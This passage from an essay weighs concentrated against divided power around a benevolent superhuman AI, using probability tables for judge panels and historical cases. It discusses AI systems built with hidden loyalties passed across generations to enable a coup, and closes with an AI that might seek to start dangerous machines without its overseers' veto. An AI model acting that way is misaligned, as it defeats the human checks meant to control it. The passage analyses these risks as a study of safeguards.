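| A single judge | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Any one of the five | 41% | 36% | almost 100% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 2.5% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | 2.0% | 59% |

The shared errors make a unanimous panel about 2,000 times more likely to approve a disastrous act. Requiring unanimity is still five times safer than relying on one judge, but hardly safer than a majority vote, and it blocks 41% of good acts. If somebody proposed one disastrous act a year for 1,000 years, independent judges would have about a 1% chance of ever approving one, while judges who share a fifth of their errors would almost certainly approve at least one.

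In the usual account of an incident during the Cuban missile crisis, parts of which historians dispute, three officers on the Soviet submarine B-59 had to agree before it could fire a nuclear torpedo. American ships were dropping practice depth charges, the submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat on board was terrible. The captain wanted to fire and the political officer agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov refused. The rule prevented the launch, but only narrowly, because all three men had the same frightening and misleading evidence, and two of them made the same mistake.

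Five copies of the teacher would share far more than a fifth of their errors. Five AIs from the same company might do no better, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that AI agents can also pick up errors from one another. A useful group would need members with different upbringings, sources of information and, if possible, kinds of mind.

Conversation complicates this. Kokotajlo points out that today's superhuman agents are organisations of people who talk to one another, and thinks this helps a lot to keep them under control. The staff of an engineering company together know more than any one engineer, but the company's plans have to pass through memos and meetings, so employees can understand them, object to them or leak them. When somebody answered that powerful companies already exploit people, Kokotajlo agreed, and said that talking helps but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Judges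 who talk can correct each other's mistakes, but a confident judge can also persuade the others of his own. They could get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by writing down their verdicts before they meet.

An organisation can also do things that none of its members understands. Yudkowsky imagines training many good people to carry out the separate steps of a computer program. If none of them can see what the whole program is doing, their goodness has no effect on it. Similarly, a judge who approves one part of the teacher's plan may not know what that part is for. Large organisations have the safety Kokotajlo describes only if somebody who might object can follow the whole plan. A vastly superhuman plan may be too long or too strange for them to follow.

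One person may also take over a group by controlling appointments to it. If the same person chooses the replacement each time one of five judges retires, that person may eventually have chosen all five. After Lenin died in 1924, a committee of senior communists led the Soviet Union. Stalin controlled appointments to party posts, which had seemed like dull office work, and by the end of the decade he had pushed out his main rivals.

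### Which warnings still apply to a kind ruler

Most writing on power concentration is about rulers people wouldn't want. The teacher is assumed to be kind, so it matters which conclusions from that writing depend on the ruler being bad.

Althaus and Baumann's argument depends almost entirely on historical autocrats. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared malevolent traits that made their rule worse, unlike autocrats who did relatively well, such as Marcus Aurelius, Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev. They admit that historians may notice such traits more readily in leaders who did great harm. If they are right, choosing a kind ruler removes much of the danger, but the benefit may not outlast that ruler. Marcus Aurelius left Rome to his son Commodus, one of its worst emperors. A ruler who never dies needs no heir, but after six hundred years she may differ from her earlier self as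 much as an heir would.

Forethought's report mostly describes how a small group could take power, and most of the methods would work equally well for a group with good intentions. Military AI might put a head of state's orders above the law. The head of an AI company might order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones, until an army was using AI with that loyalty. A few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves. Seizing part of an army could be enough, since a few battalions have overthrown governments when the other forces didn't intervene. The report objects to such a coup partly because it might lead to atrocities, but also because, whatever the leaders' intentions, it would be illegitimate and might be permanent.

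Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, separates the two kinds of harm most clearly. Tyranny requires a ruler who is cruel or selfish, or who becomes so. Other harms could follow even under a benevolent one:

| Harm | Does it need a bad ruler? |
|---|---|
| Mass killing and repression | Yes, or a good one whom power corrupts |
| Most people have no say in their future | No |
| Fewer values and ways of life survive | No, though a tolerant ruler could limit it |
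| Nobody questions the prevailing morality | No, but a ruler who reflects might question it herself |
| Nobody can reverse the arrangement | No |

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still a slave. This is a reason not to give up having a say in exchange for safety and wealth, though some people will think the exchange worthwhile. Even if the master never interferes, the slave has to hope every morning that the master is still in a good mood. Similarly, if the teacher gives her subjects everything they ask for, they live well by her permission and would have no way to object if she withdrew it.

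Hadshar asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Even a kind ruler has blind spots, as did the Virginia planter who was kind to his family. When power is divided, someone who sees the mistake may be able to act on it. Hadshar accepts that a ruler who cares about learning what is right might reflect more than a divided world would. Even so, that ruler would draw on a narrower range of experience.

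Irreversibility is probably the most important of these harms, because it makes the others worse. To make sure that a ruler stays kind, other people need enough power of their own to stop her if she doesn't, even against her will.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benevolent AI. It argues that the United States has done well for 250 years because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents, and that nobody, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. But divided power protects those who have a share of it, and enslaved people had none. The same checks protected slaveholders for decades, since the southern states could block laws against slavery in the Senate, and it took a civil war to free the slaves.

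### What divided power costs

Hadshar also gives the case for concentrating power. A single AI developer would have no rivals to race, so it could take more care. A country with no equal would have no other great power to fight. If only one group had access to dangerous technology, fewer people could use it to make a plague. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that if several people each command AI of this kind, any one of them might try to subjugate the rest.

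As the table of judges shows, much depends on whether one bad actor is enough to cause disaster. Suppose the world has five equal powers instead of one ruler, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming murderous. If it takes three of them together to overwhelm the others, the chance of disaster is 0.9%, compared with 10% under a single ruler. But if any one of them can destroy everybody, the chance is 41%. Dividing power is therefore much safer when the others can stop an attacker, but much more dangerous when they can't. They often could when attackers used swords and armies, but stopping engineered diseases may be far harder unless vaccines and air filters improve as quickly as the weapons.

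Divided power is also vulnerable to shared errors. If all five powers buy their military AI from the same supplier, a hidden loyalty in that AI could compromise all five at once. Forethought recommends that governments buy from several suppliers and that nobody command enough military AI to stage a coup alone.

It is less clear how often rivals fight. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* claims that powerful agents with conflicting goals overwhelmingly end up cooperating, avoiding conflict or ignoring one another. That describes most companies and most neighbouring countries in most years. But a single exception could destroy civilisation, and profitable trade between Europe's powers did not prevent them from going to war in 1914.

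The record of unequal power is mixed as well. Wars between states were rare from about 1990 to 2015, when no country could match the United States, but peace between rulers did not always protect their subjects. The United States did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda or the wars in Congo during those years. The Mongol conquests and the European colonial empires came from great inequality of power, and they killed enormous numbers of people who were too weak to resist.

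Dividing power can also prevent people from acting. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, any deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. A deputy first used this right to break up a session in 1652. By the middle of the next century hardly any session finished its business, partly because foreign powers bribed deputies to object. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but within four years Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. Giving everyone a veto is safe only when it is safe to do nothing. Against an approaching asteroid or another country's army, the five judges who must all agree would fail to approve a good defence 41% of the time.

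Concentrating power is still not a safe way to avoid these dangers. Hadshar notes that the attempt could cause a disaster, since rivals who believe that one of them is about to win everything have good reason to take big risks. Other ways to reduce the dangers include treaties, inspections and domestic regulation. Some measures guard against power grabs by both people and AIs. For example, an audit for hidden loyalties can find that an AI secretly serves a general or its own goals.

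Dividing the schoolteacher's power would be difficult because everybody else is so slow. A parliament that debated her proposal for a month would keep her waiting for 83 years. If it could only complain afterwards, its complaint would arrive long after she had moved on. But a slow parliament could still hold a veto if some of her most dangerous machines wouldn't start without its signature. While she waited, she could improve the proposal, but she could also look for a way to start the machines without the signature.
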